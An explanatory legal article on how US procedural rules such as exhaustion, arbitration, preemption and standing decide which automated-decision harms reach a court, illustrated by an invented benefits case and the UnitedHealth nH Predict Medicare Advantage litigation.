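# How Procedural Rules Decide Which Automated-Decision Harms Reach a Court

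## The rules a complaint must pass before a judge considers the decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Government agencies, insurers, employers and landlords use software to cut benefits, refuse claims, flag fraud and rank applicants, and people who think the result was wrong sometimes sue. In the United States, judges apply threshold rules to these lawsuits before considering whether the decision was unlawful, a question lawyers call the merits. These rules determine whether the court may hear the claim and which parts of it remain. Some come from the Constitution, others from statutes, contracts or earlier court rulings, and most are older than the software.

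These rules strongly affect who gets a remedy. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions in disputes involving AI. They concluded that the outcomes depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing statutes cover.

An invented case shows how the rules work. Nora Blake receives $410 a month from her state toward childcare. In March the agency writes that it has stopped the payments because her household earns too much, which is false. A contractor runs a program for the agency that matches names on the benefit roll against a wage database, and it has credited her with the earnings of another Nora Blake two counties away. The letter doesn't mention the program or the contractor.

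### Appeals inside the agency

The letter gives Nora 15 days to appeal. If she misses the deadline, she may also lose her chance to sue, because a rule called exhaustion requires people to finish an agency's own appeals before going to court. Legislatures usually write this requirement into the statute that governs the benefit, and judges sometimes impose it where no statute does.

In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), a prisoner's case, the Supreme Court explained why people may have to appeal within an agency before suing it. An appeal gives the agency a chance to correct its own mistake, and it usually costs less than a lawsuit. It also creates a record while memories are fresh. Agency expertise is another reason, though a weak one in some disputes. In *McKart v. United States* (1969), the Court held that a draft appeal board needed no particular expertise to interpret a statute.

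Ngo had complained to the prison about six months after it restricted his activities, although the limit was 15 working days. He argued that he had exhausted his appeals because none remained open to him. The Court disagreed, holding that exhaustion means using every step properly and on time. The ruling interpreted a statute about prisoners, but the Court took the meaning of "exhaustion" from administrative law generally. If Nora leaves the letter in a drawer for three weeks, a similar rule could bar a lawsuit she has not yet considered.

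She does have a way around it. Section 1983 is the federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating federal rights, and since *Patsy v. Florida Board of Regents* (1982) plaintiffs have not normally had to exhaust anything before using it, as Nahmod Law's *Supreme Court in Williams v. Reed Reverses Alabama Supreme Court Narrowly* (2025) explains. (Congress made an exception for prisoners, which is why Ngo lost.)

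The extent of that freedom is less clear in state courts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Reed* (2025), 21 Alabama workers had sued in state court, alleging that the state was taking unlawfully long to process their unemployment claims. One said the state had never scheduled a hearing on his appeal. Alabama's courts dismissed the suit because the workers had not finished the appeals process they accused the state of delaying. The justices reversed, five to four, reasoning that Alabama had in effect made its officials immune from complaints about delay. They left open whether a state may require exhaustion for other Section 1983 claims in its own courts.

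For someone like Nora, a footnote in the opinion matters more than the holding. According to the footnote, a person who claims that the state denied her a fair procedure will "usually lose" if she hasn't tried that procedure, because the state has not yet failed to provide it. So even where she is allowed to skip the appeal, skipping it is probably a bad idea.

### Which court, or no court

Suppose Nora appeals, loses, and finds a lawyer who discovers that the contractor exists. The lawyer drafts a Section 1983 claim against the head of the agency, arguing that the letter violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair notice and a hearing, because it told Nora too little to contest the cut. The lawyer also drafts a state-law negligence claim against the contractor.

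A state court could hear both of Nora's claims. Federal courts may hear only the kinds of case that the Constitution and Congress assign to them, chiefly disputes over federal law and disputes between citizens of different states, which leaves ordinary state-law cases to state courts. Because Nora's complaint includes a federal claim, the defendants can move it to federal court if she files in state court, and they may already plan to seek arbitration from there. The law firm Freshfields describes a suit that delivery drivers filed in state court. The employer moved the case to federal court and then asked the judge there to refer it to arbitration.

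An arbitration clause is a contract term that commits the parties to resolve disputes before a private decision-maker instead of a court. Nora accepted one when she clicked through the terms of the contractor's payment portal. The clause is binding because of the contract and the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce such agreements. Freer (2022) points out in *Rational Actors, Class Action Waivers, and the Emergence of Mass Individual Arbitration* that for sixty years courts applied the Act to contracts between businesses. They extended it to consumer and employment contracts later.

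*Mandatory Arbitration and the Federal Arbitration Act*, a report for Congress by Shimabukuro and Staman (2017), gives the usual defence of arbitration, that it is quick and cheap, alongside consumer advocates' complaint that companies impose one-sided terms. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to organized labor, objects in particular to clauses that also ban class actions, which stop customers or workers from joining together against a practice that affects all of them. This objection seems more serious for automated decisions, because even a fast, fair arbitration over Nora's $410 would do nothing about the program.

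If either side asks, a federal judge must pause the claim against the contractor during arbitration instead of dismissing it, under a unanimous Supreme Court ruling described in SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024). The same court can later confirm the arbitrator's award or set it aside, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Confirms Post-Award Jurisdiction After Federal Court Stays Claims Under FAA* (2026). But the grounds for setting an award aside are narrow, such as fraud or bias, and an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is generally not enough. A judge may therefore handle the case twice without ever considering whether the contractor was negligent.

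### When federal law displaces the claim

If Nora had never clicked on those terms, the contractor could still argue that federal law already governs the matching of wage records, so state negligence law does not apply. This argument relies on preemption, the principle that federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) separates express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into a statute, from implied preemption, where a court infers it. Preemption often serves to keep the law uniform across the country. The 2019 edition describes rulings against state laws that would frustrate a single national system or go beyond a ceiling that Congress meant to set.

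Express preemption clauses can be very broad. ERISA, the 1974 federal law that governs most employer-provided health and pension plans, displaces state laws that "relate to" those plans. According to Thomson Reuters, that includes any state law that refers to such a plan or has a connection with one. If the software had refused Nora a medical claim under an employer's plan, her negligence claim would probably have failed.

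If federal law preempts a plaintiff's state claim, her remaining options depend on whether the federal statute gives her a private right of action, meaning the power to sue under it herself. Some statutes do, often with smaller remedies than state law offers. Others leave enforcement to officials, so a court may dismiss her state claim and leave her with no federal claim to replace it. Preemption can also help the plaintiff. In *Williams v. Reed*, Section 1983 preempted Alabama's exhaustion rule.

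### Standing, and two ways to attack it

Federal courts, unlike many state courts, also require standing. The plaintiff must have a real injury, the defendant must have caused it, and a ruling must be able to remedy it. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court said standing is meant to limit judges to settling particular people's rights and to leave general complaints about government to politics.

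Nora can easily show a loss, since she lost $410 a month. This is harder for her neighbor, because the program has attached a stranger's wages to his file too, but the agency has not yet acted on them. He must show that a loss has happened or is likely to happen soon, and a wrong entry in a file may not be enough. Nora's past loss would not be enough for the judge to order the agency to stop using the program, because an order about the future requires a likely future injury.

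The justices accept that, because of standing, federal courts "may never need to decide some contested legal questions". *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing*, a law review article, argues that the tests for standing are so malleable that judges can adjust them depending on whether they want to reach the merits. Dissenting justices have accused their colleagues of something similar.

Standing concerns jurisdiction, the court's power to hear the case, which a defendant can challenge in two ways. In a facial challenge, the contractor argues that Nora's allegations, even if true, describe no real injury. The judge then assumes the allegations are true and considers only the complaint. In a factual challenge, the contractor disputes the allegations themselves, for instance with bank records showing that the agency repaid her within a week. The judge may then weigh evidence, and Nora has to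 produce some of her own, which can be difficult so early because the defendants hold most of the records. If the disputed fact is also central to the merits, courts usually leave it for a later stage.

A judge also does not have to take these questions in a fixed order. According to vLex's summary, the Supreme Court's 2007 *Sinochem* decision lets federal courts choose among "threshold grounds for denying audience to a case on the merits", so a judge can dismiss a case on the easiest ground and leave the rest undecided.

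### Late claims, immune officials and group lawsuits

Time limits on lawsuits come mostly from statutes. They protect defendants from having to answer old claims after the evidence is gone. Congress set no limit for Section 1983, so courts borrow the state's limit for personal-injury suits, often two or three years. The time generally starts to run when the person knows, or should know, of the injury. Nora knew in March that her money had stopped, but she did not know why, and courts differ on how much of the cause a person must know before the time starts to run.

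Some deadlines are jurisdictional, which means a court cannot excuse lateness for any reason. If a deadline is not jurisdictional, the defendant can lose the objection by failing to raise it, and the court may be able to excuse lateness. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes a unanimous 2024 ruling that the 60-day limit for appealing certain federal employment decisions is not jurisdictional.

Sovereign immunity gives the agency a defence that the contractor usually lacks. The courts derive it from the Constitution's structure and its Eleventh Amendment, and it protects state treasuries and the states' independence. It generally prevents people from suing a state for money in federal court unless the state consents or Congress validly overrides the protection. Nora can still sue the head of the agency for an order governing future conduct, but that order cannot make the state pay what it already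 withheld. If she sues an official personally for damages, the official can claim qualified immunity, a judge-made rule that protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The rule is meant to keep officials from fearing personal ruin over a reasonable mistake. Few earlier cases concern wage-matching programs, so the official will argue that no such right was clearly established.

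Finally, Nora's lawyer wants to sue on behalf of everyone the program got wrong. A class action is one lawsuit for many people with similar claims, and a judge must approve it, which is called certification. In federal court, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the test. The group must be too large for everyone to join individually and must share a common question, and its representative must have a typical claim and represent the others adequately. For a damages class, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Class actions avoid repeated lawsuits over the same questions and give people with small losses a realistic way to sue. Yu and Hutson found 37 class actions in their collection, most of them under consumer protection statutes.

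### What a dismissal settles

Defendants raise most of these arguments in a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. Suppose the judge in Nora's case rules on everything at once. Her negligence claim goes to arbitration, her demand for the withheld payments fails because of sovereign immunity, and her request for an order requiring clearer letters goes forward.

The negligence claim can still proceed, but before a different decision-maker. A case may also go to an agency that must first finish an appeal, or back to a state court if the federal court finds no standing. A dismissal for lack of standing is "without prejudice", which means Nora may try again in a court with the power to hear her case.

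The demand for back payments is over, at least in federal court. A claim filed after its time limit is usually over everywhere, and so is a preempted claim for which federal law offers no substitute. Lawyers treat some of these dismissals as final judgments, even though no judge has examined whether the program matched the right Nora Blake. In practice, a claim that the court only sent elsewhere can end too, because someone who would have to arbitrate alone over a few hundred dollars may give up.

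The request for clearer letters survives, but it is narrower than the complaint she filed. Letting it proceed is not a finding against the agency, because on a motion to dismiss the judge normally takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation if she proved them. The agency can still show that its letters were adequate, and the parties may settle before anyone rules on the point. In *Williams v. Reed*, the justices revived the workers' suit and added, "We take no position on the merits of those claims."

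### What software changes

Legislators and judges made nearly all of these rules without software in mind, and much of the time the rules work the same way for a human decision. The first difference is that a caseworker who misreads a file harms one family, while the matching program can make the same error for 9,000 families and withhold $3.69 million a month. That repetition helps with class certification, because all 9,000 families share the question of whether names alone are a fair basis for cutting benefits.

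When one program makes the same error for many families, the case for exhaustion, the rule that they must finish the agency's appeals before suing, is weaker. The official who hears Nora's appeal can correct her income and leave the program running, and the agency can go on correcting families one at a time without learning that their errors share a cause. Each family has also lost too little to pay for a lawsuit. Six months without the subsidy costs Nora $2,460, which would not cover many hours of a lawyer's time, so a clause that bans class actions can be enough to keep these claims out of court.

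People may also not know that software was involved in a decision. The letter did not tell Nora that a program had read her file, and a person who believes that a clerk made a mistake has little reason to look for others in the same position. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ties this lack of awareness to due process. It notes that the European Union lets people challenge certain automated decisions, but only the few that software makes without human involvement. Knowing about the software is also not enough to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a person needs the data the system used about her, the chance to add to it, and a way to test the system with altered inputs. She also needs to know whether equally good models would have reached a different answer.

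Plaintiffs rarely have the evidence they need when they file. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found that missing evidence often determines whether a claim can proceed. A company may reply that a human made the final decision, or that it did not use the software in this person's case. The plaintiff needs internal records to answer, but to get them she must first show why she needs them. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence in criminal cases, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. They note that such imbalances are not unique to AI. Courts have long dealt with cases in which one side holds all the technical evidence.

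The software does not have to be sophisticated, either. Nora's program compares names. Other agencies or companies may use a fixed formula, a points score or a model that makes predictions from past cases, and the person affected can still receive the same uninformative letter with the same 15 days to appeal. Researchers who study these disputes therefore have to use a wide range of search terms. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which analyzed 168 legal cases from 19 countries, searched for "scoring system" and "risk assessment" as well as "machine learning". Yu and Hutson looked for opinions with the words "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. Hardly anyone would call a program like Nora's artificial intelligence, so a lawsuit over one would probably not have been among their 559.

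## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: when patients cannot finish the appeals

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage under contract with the federal government. During his recovery, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company acknowledges that it received appeals on his behalf and that his later care was not covered. Lokken has since died.

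Gene Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over coverage denials they blamed on a program called nH Predict. None of them had finished Medicare's appeals process, and a court would normally dismiss a lawsuit for that reason. The judge excused them from that requirement but dismissed five of their seven claims on a different ground.

### What the patients say the program does

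The dispute concerns post-acute care, the nursing, therapy and other help that people need after a hospital stay. The insurer decides whether to cover the care, either before it starts or while it is going on, so a denial can come partway through treatment and force the patient to pay for the rest or leave.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes nH Predict as a program that compares a person's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It uses the comparison to estimate how long the person should need care and to give a target discharge date. UnitedHealth has owned the developer, naviHealth, since 2020.

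The patients allege that UnitedHealth treated nH Predict's estimates as decisions, although an estimate does not by itself deny coverage. They allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from it. If the target applied to each patient, a 17-day prediction would have left an employee about four hours of leeway. The patients also say that employees refused to hand over nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary.

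UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In a footnote to its *Defendants' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024), it wrote that physicians apply Medicare's rules to decide whether a stay is medically necessary and how long it should last. The judge summarized this footnote as a denial of "any use" of nH Predict, which is broader than what the company wrote. In 2026 UnitedHealth was arguing that it had not used the program before July 2019, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether physicians weighed the program's prediction along with everything else or approved whatever it produced.

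### Four levels of appeal

Judge John Tunheim set out the Medicare appeals in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). After the insurer denies a claim, the patient has four levels:

1. An appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews coverage decisions.
2. A request that the same organization reconsider.
3. A hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch.
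4. A hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council.

The patients count five stages because they start with the original claim to the insurer. They can go to federal court only after the Council's decision.

The patients who sued had stopped at different levels of appeal, partly because of illness and money. According to the lawsuit, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts it, plaintiff Carol Clemens had trouble swallowing, could say only a few words and could not walk without help. She could not afford to stay in her facility, went home on January 3, 2024, and fell three days later. Three days after the fall, she was in an emergency room with a severe brain bleed. Her doctor then ordered rehabilitation until February 29, but UnitedHealth covered it only until February 15. By April she had paid $16,768 herself.

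The patients also blame the insurer, and the ruling depended on this part of their account. They allege that when someone wins an appeal, UnitedHealth quickly issues a new denial, so the person must start again at the first level of appeal. They also allege that when an appeal does reach the late stages, UnitedHealth pays the claim.

If a Quality Improvement Organization restores a woman's coverage on Monday and UnitedHealth sends her a new denial on Thursday, she has won only a few days of care and must start again at the first level of appeal. If she instead persists through three levels and UnitedHealth pays just before the Council rules, she has her money but no adverse final decision to take to court. In either case, no judge examines how the insurer decides. Similarly, the Australian government continued its Robodebt debt-collection scheme after losing cases before a tribunal.

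UnitedHealth denies both practices.

### Why the judge excused the unfinished appeals

A person who sues a state official under Section 1983 can usually skip the agency's appeals, but Medicare patients cannot. The Medicare Act requires them to get a final decision from the Secretary of Health and Human Services before a federal court may hear any claim "arising under" the Act.

The patients argued that their claims did not arise under the Medicare Act because they were suing under state law and challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, whatever the result in any one case. Tunheim rejected this argument, citing *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984). The plaintiffs in *Ringer* challenged the legality of a federal ruling that barred Medicare payment for a particular operation, but the Supreme Court treated their challenge as a demand that Medicare pay for the surgery. Under *Ringer*, a claim arises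 under the Medicare Act if the Act provides both the standing and the substantive basis for it, or if the claim is "inextricably intertwined" with a decision about benefits. Tunheim reasoned that the patients' real grievance was UnitedHealth's refusal to cover them, so they were subject to the appeals requirement.

He then split the requirement into two parts, following *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986). The first, presentment, requires the patient to have submitted a claim for benefits, and no court can excuse its absence. UnitedHealth argued that the patients had failed even this, but Tunheim found that they must have submitted claims, since UnitedHealth had denied them. A court can excuse the second part, exhaustion itself.

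Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court deciding whether to excuse a plaintiff from finishing the appeals asks whether the claim is collateral (separate from the demand for benefits), whether waiting would cause irreparable injury, and whether finishing them would be futile.

The patients lost on the collateral factor. Tunheim had just held that their claims were bound up with benefits, and he found it hard to imagine how such claims could also be "wholly collateral" to those benefits. The patients cited earlier cases with similar facts in which courts had found claims collateral, but he answered that those courts had not first asked whether the claims arose under the statute.

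Irreparable injury was easier to show because the patients' care stopped. Some patients declined treatment they could not pay for and got worse, and some died. A payment two years later does not repair that harm. A late payment is usually thought to make up for a wrongly withheld one, and the same court had found no irreparable harm in *Timmerman v. Thompson* (2004), but in that case the benefits continued during the appeal.

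On futility, Tunheim reasoned that if UnitedHealth issues a new denial after each appeal it loses and pays the few claims that get far, as alleged, it would be "virtually impossible" for any claim to finish the four levels. The appeals could then neither correct errors nor build a record for a court, which are among the reasons for requiring them.

That left the patients with two factors out of three. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, has not settled whether two are enough. It joined the factors with "and" in 1993 but with "or" in 2001. Tunheim relied on a passage in *Bowen* under which judges should avoid "mechanical application" of the factors and consider the purposes of exhaustion. His reading is reasonable, but if the appeals court required all three factors, it would have little choice but to reverse, because he found against the patients on one of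 them.

The ruling also depends on allegations that nobody has proved, which Tunheim took as true because UnitedHealth had challenged only the wording of the complaint. A patient who stopped at level two probably wouldn't know what UnitedHealth does with appeals at level four, so the plaintiffs will need the company's own records to show it. UnitedHealth still included failure to finish the appeals in the defences it filed in September 2026.

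### The insurer's case for finishing the appeals

UnitedHealth mainly argued that judges have no power to make this exception. It read *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) as letting a court excuse exhaustion only when the plaintiff raises a constitutional question, and the patients raised none. Tunheim rejected this argument in a footnote. He wrote that *Califano* establishes a presumption that courts can review constitutional questions, which does not rule out a waiver in other cases.

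The best evidence for a more practical argument for requiring patients to finish the appeals is their own allegation that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. If so, the appeals work very well. When a woman needs two more weeks of physical therapy, an independent reviewer who understands physical therapy is better placed to look at her chart than a federal judge in a case that has lasted three years. On this view, a court that lets people skip the appeals sends them away from the remedy most likely to get them their care.

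The patients answer that an appeal fixes one denial but leaves the method unchanged, and Nora Blake could say the same about her state's matching program. UnitedHealth admits that Quality Improvement Organizations can overturn individual denials, but it does not admit that patients have no way to challenge the systematic process. It is hard to see how an appeal would let them do so, since a reviewer has no reason to ask whether managers punish employees for departing from a prediction.

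Which argument is better depends on what the patient wants. UnitedHealth's argument is strong for a patient who wants the insurer to pay for a specific stay, provided that a win on appeal lasts. The alleged new denials matter so much to the case because they would make even a 90 percent success rate on appeal of little use.

### What a 90 percent reversal rate measures

The patients' lawyers call the 90 percent figure an "error rate" in the complaint's opening paragraph, and news coverage often repeats the phrase. Later in the complaint, they describe it as the share of denials reversed through internal appeals or proceedings before administrative law judges. They offer the figure "upon information and belief", a phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. They give a separate figure of over 80 percent for refusals of prior authorization, where the insurer declines in advance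 to cover care. Both figures cover only denials that somebody appealed.

The complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at roughly 0.2 percent. At these rates, out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody reviews the other 99,800. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all were wrong, and the reversal rate alone cannot narrow that range.

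It would be a mistake to assume that the unreviewed denials resemble the reviewed ones, because patients do not appeal at random. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 denials are wrong, and that reviewers always get it right. People with a good case are more likely to bother, so say that 0.9 percent of the wrongly denied appeal and only 0.025 percent of the rightly denied:

| | Denials | Appeals | Reversed |
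|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 20,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Correct denials | 80,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 180 |

The reversal rate is 90 percent, and the error rate is 20 percent. With other assumptions, the same reversal rate would fit an error rate of 5 or 60 percent.

Selection can also hide errors, because someone in Clemens's condition, unable to say more than a few words, might have an excellent case and never appeal. Reviewers sometimes reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent better records, which does not mean the first decision was careless given the records available at the time.

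The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage could be quite different from 0.2 percent. The complaint's footnote for that figure cites a study by KFF, a health policy research organization, of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. A higher appeal rate would narrow the range of possible error rates, but a small increase would leave it wide. If 10 percent of patients appealed and 90 percent of those appeals succeeded, the error rate could still be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

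The figure is also not specific to nH Predict. UnitedHealth responded that the allegation appears to draw on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other insurers.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, cites a U.S. Senate investigation as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rate covers all of these claims, so patients' choices about appealing cannot distort it. The increase suggests that something changed in 2019, but it does not show that the additional denials were wrong, since UnitedHealth could reply that it had previously approved too many claims. Settling that would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of denials.

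Tunheim based his finding that further appeals would be futile on the repeated denials and the late payments. He recounted the 90 percent figure among the allegations but did not rely on it to excuse the unfinished appeals.

### How preemption removed five claims

After allowing the patients to sue despite their unfinished appeals, Tunheim considered whether federal law had displaced their state-law claims. UnitedHealth had argued this first in its brief and exhaustion second. That order makes sense for a defendant, because a dismissal for unfinished appeals may be only temporary.

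The Medicare Act provides that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "shall supersede any State law or regulation", except for state laws on licensing and plan solvency. Until 2003, the clause displaced only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards. Congress removed that limit, so a federal standard can now displace a state rule even if an insurer could easily comply with both.

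The patients argued that "law or regulation" means statutes and rules, which would leave judge-made law on matters like contracts and bad faith untouched. They cited *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which the Supreme Court read similar words in a boat safety statute that way. Tunheim found that the Medicare Act's "any" is broader than the boat statute's "a law or regulation", and that the Medicare Act lacks the boat statute's separate clause preserving common-law liability.

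He took the test from *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Wehbi* (2021), an Eighth Circuit decision on a state law about pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer drug coverage. Under *Wehbi*, federal law preempts a state rule that regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or otherwise frustrates the purpose of one. A "standard" here means a provision of the statute or a published federal regulation.

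Several regulations closely cover the subject of the patients' claims. One of them, 42 C.F.R. 422.101, addresses which services a plan must cover and requires the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Another, 42 C.F.R. 422.566, governs how plans make coverage decisions.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes forward | The court need only compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own documents |
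| Breach of the implied duty of good faith in a contract | Goes forward | The same |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The court would have to decide which care the plan owed, a federal subject |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | The court would have to judge whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable |
| Negligence under Oregon's claims-handling law | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how and when insurers decide claims and notify patients |
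| Unfair insurance practices, Minnesota | Dismissed | Federal rules already govern how insurers decide claims |
| Unfair competition, California | Dismissed | The same |

The patients also cited *Wehbi* to defend their claims under the three state statutes. Under *Wehbi*, states could fill in details where a federal rule is very general. Tunheim rejected the argument because states do not traditionally control Medicare coverage decisions, the federal rules here are fairly specific, and a state requirement to use "reasonable standards" would add no detail.

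The court dismissed the broadest accusations in the complaint, including the bad faith claim. That claim would have required it to consider whether it is reasonable to let a prediction decide how long an old man stays in a nursing home, the question most people would want a court to answer. UnitedHealth defends this outcome by arguing that Congress wanted Medicare Advantage to be a purely federal program. An insurer that operates in every state would otherwise face fifty different standards of reasonableness for the same federal benefit. But the patient's remedy under the federal rule on individual medical review is an appeals process, and these patients say that process does not work.

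The two surviving claims rest on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. A judge can enforce that statement as a promise under ordinary contract law, without deciding what good medical review looks like. Tunheim denied UnitedHealth permission to seek reconsideration but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

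This is a narrow basis for a lawsuit about software. If the documents had not said who makes coverage decisions, the patients might have had no claim left. An insurer could try to avoid a similar case by rewording them.

The two halves of the ruling are also in some tension. For exhaustion, Tunheim held that all seven claims were bound up with Medicare benefits, but for preemption, he held that the contract claims were independent of the Medicare Act. The tests are different, however. Under *Ringer*, exhaustion depends on what the plaintiff is really complaining about, while under *Wehbi*, preemption depends on whether the state rule governs the same matter as a federal one. A patient can therefore complain about a denied benefit and still rely on a private promise. UnitedHealth had argued that the plan contracts derive from the Medicare Act, though, and it could press that point again if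 the case reaches the Eighth Circuit.

### What the patients gained by getting into court

The main benefit of a claim surviving dismissal is discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its evidence. The court had paused discovery in August 2024 while UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss was pending. After the ruling, UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into two stages. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the cases of the eight named plaintiffs, and the company would then have asked for judgment. Evidence about other patients would have come later, if at all.

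Elkins refused in September 2025. She explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) that the plan would save time only if UnitedHealth won at the first stage, because otherwise the parties would have to do everything twice. She also expected constant arguments about which documents concerned the named plaintiffs and which concerned the class. UnitedHealth's proposal had some basis, since courts sometimes take a narrow question first when the answer could end a case cheaply, and whether a physician decided eight particular claims sounds like such a question. But UnitedHealth would have controlled nearly all the evidence on it, and eight files might reveal very little about an alleged company-wide practice.

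The parties were back in front of her in February 2026 over what UnitedHealth had to hand over. Her order of March 9 gave the patients a good deal:

- policies and training for nursing-facility claims from January 2017, two and a half years before the company says it began using nH Predict, so that the patients can compare practices before and after;
- documents that analyze or discuss nH Predict, including its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, with the names of the people who developed it;
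- records on the purchase of naviHealth that concern post-acute claims or expected savings on them;
- performance, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care;
- documents from UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board about its oversight of the program;
- documents on government investigations into its use of nH Predict or other AI tools on post-acute claims.

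Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. Cen and colleagues found courts similarly reluctant to order disclosure for TrueAllele, but the reason here follows from the preemption ruling. The surviving claims depend on who made the decisions. Patients don't need to know how the program calculated its predictions to prove that it made the decisions, so Elkins did not consider the calculation relevant. Had the bad faith claim survived, the patients could have argued that the quality of the predictions was central to whether UnitedHealth acted reasonably. The case could now end with a verdict on whether nH Predict replaced physicians and no finding on the quality of its predictions.

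InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the judge moved the company's compliance deadline from March 30 to April 29 after its lawyers cited the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) granted a further short extension. The patients did not oppose either extension.

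### Can patients sue over a price the government approved?

In 2026 the argument shifted to money. One way to measure the patients' loss is to add up what they paid for care that UnitedHealth should have covered. That sum is different for every person, which makes it awkward for a class action. The patients' lawyers also proposed a measure that works for everyone in the plan. Members paid for insurance in which clinicians make the decisions, the theory goes, and they got a cheaper product, so each of them overpaid. (Members who sued Humana over the same software, in *Barrows*, built their case on the premium instead of the denial.)

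UnitedHealth responded by invoking the filed-rate doctrine. In some regulated industries, a company must submit its prices to a regulator for approval. Under the doctrine, a customer cannot win damages by arguing that an approved price should have been lower, even if the company obtained the approval by fraud. The doctrine keeps judges from setting rates piecemeal and keeps customers who sue from getting a better price than those who don't.

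The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, reviews Medicare Advantage prices, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). Each year a plan submits a bid with its projected cost per member per month, which CMS approves or rejects. If the bid is above a benchmark for the area, premiums or other sources make up the difference. If it is below, the government keeps part of the difference and the plan spends the rest on extra benefits. Many members pay no premium, which is a problem for an overpayment theory whether or not the filed-rate defence succeeds.

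According to UnitedHealth, the patients' lawyers revealed in a call on April 30, 2026 that they meant to challenge the bids. The company describes their theory as being that it gave CMS inaccurate predictions of how much care members would use and so won approval for rates that were too high. UnitedHealth told them two weeks later that it would raise the filed-rate defence, and on August 10 it asked the court for permission to add it, although the deadline for such changes had passed in May 2025.

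In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), the patients' lawyers replied that the company should have anticipated this. The original 2023 complaint alleged overpayment, and they had used the phrase "price premium" in a formal disclosure in July 2024. They also had a precedent from the same court, *Taqueria El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*, a class action against auto insurers. *Auto Insurers Can't Add Defense In Health Care Coverage Suit* (Tay, 2022) reports that the court refused to let those insurers add the same defence late. UnitedHealth pointed out that discovery in *Taqueria* had already closed by then.

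They also disagreed about the substance. In an invented example, a member pays $50 a month, and her lawyers claim that a plan in which software decides is worth only $42. If they base the $42 on what CMS would have approved had UnitedHealth been candid, a jury would have to redo the regulator's work, and the doctrine probably bars the claim. If they accept $50 as a fair price for the plan as described and ask how much less the plan she received was worth, the approved rate stays the same. Riebel and colleagues cite decisions that let claims of this second kind proceed, including a later ruling in *Taqueria* itself, where the regulator had never seen the practice. UnitedHealth answers that a filed rate includes the service as well as the price, and cites a 1924 Supreme Court case in which the doctrine blocked a complaint about when a railroad supplied its cars.

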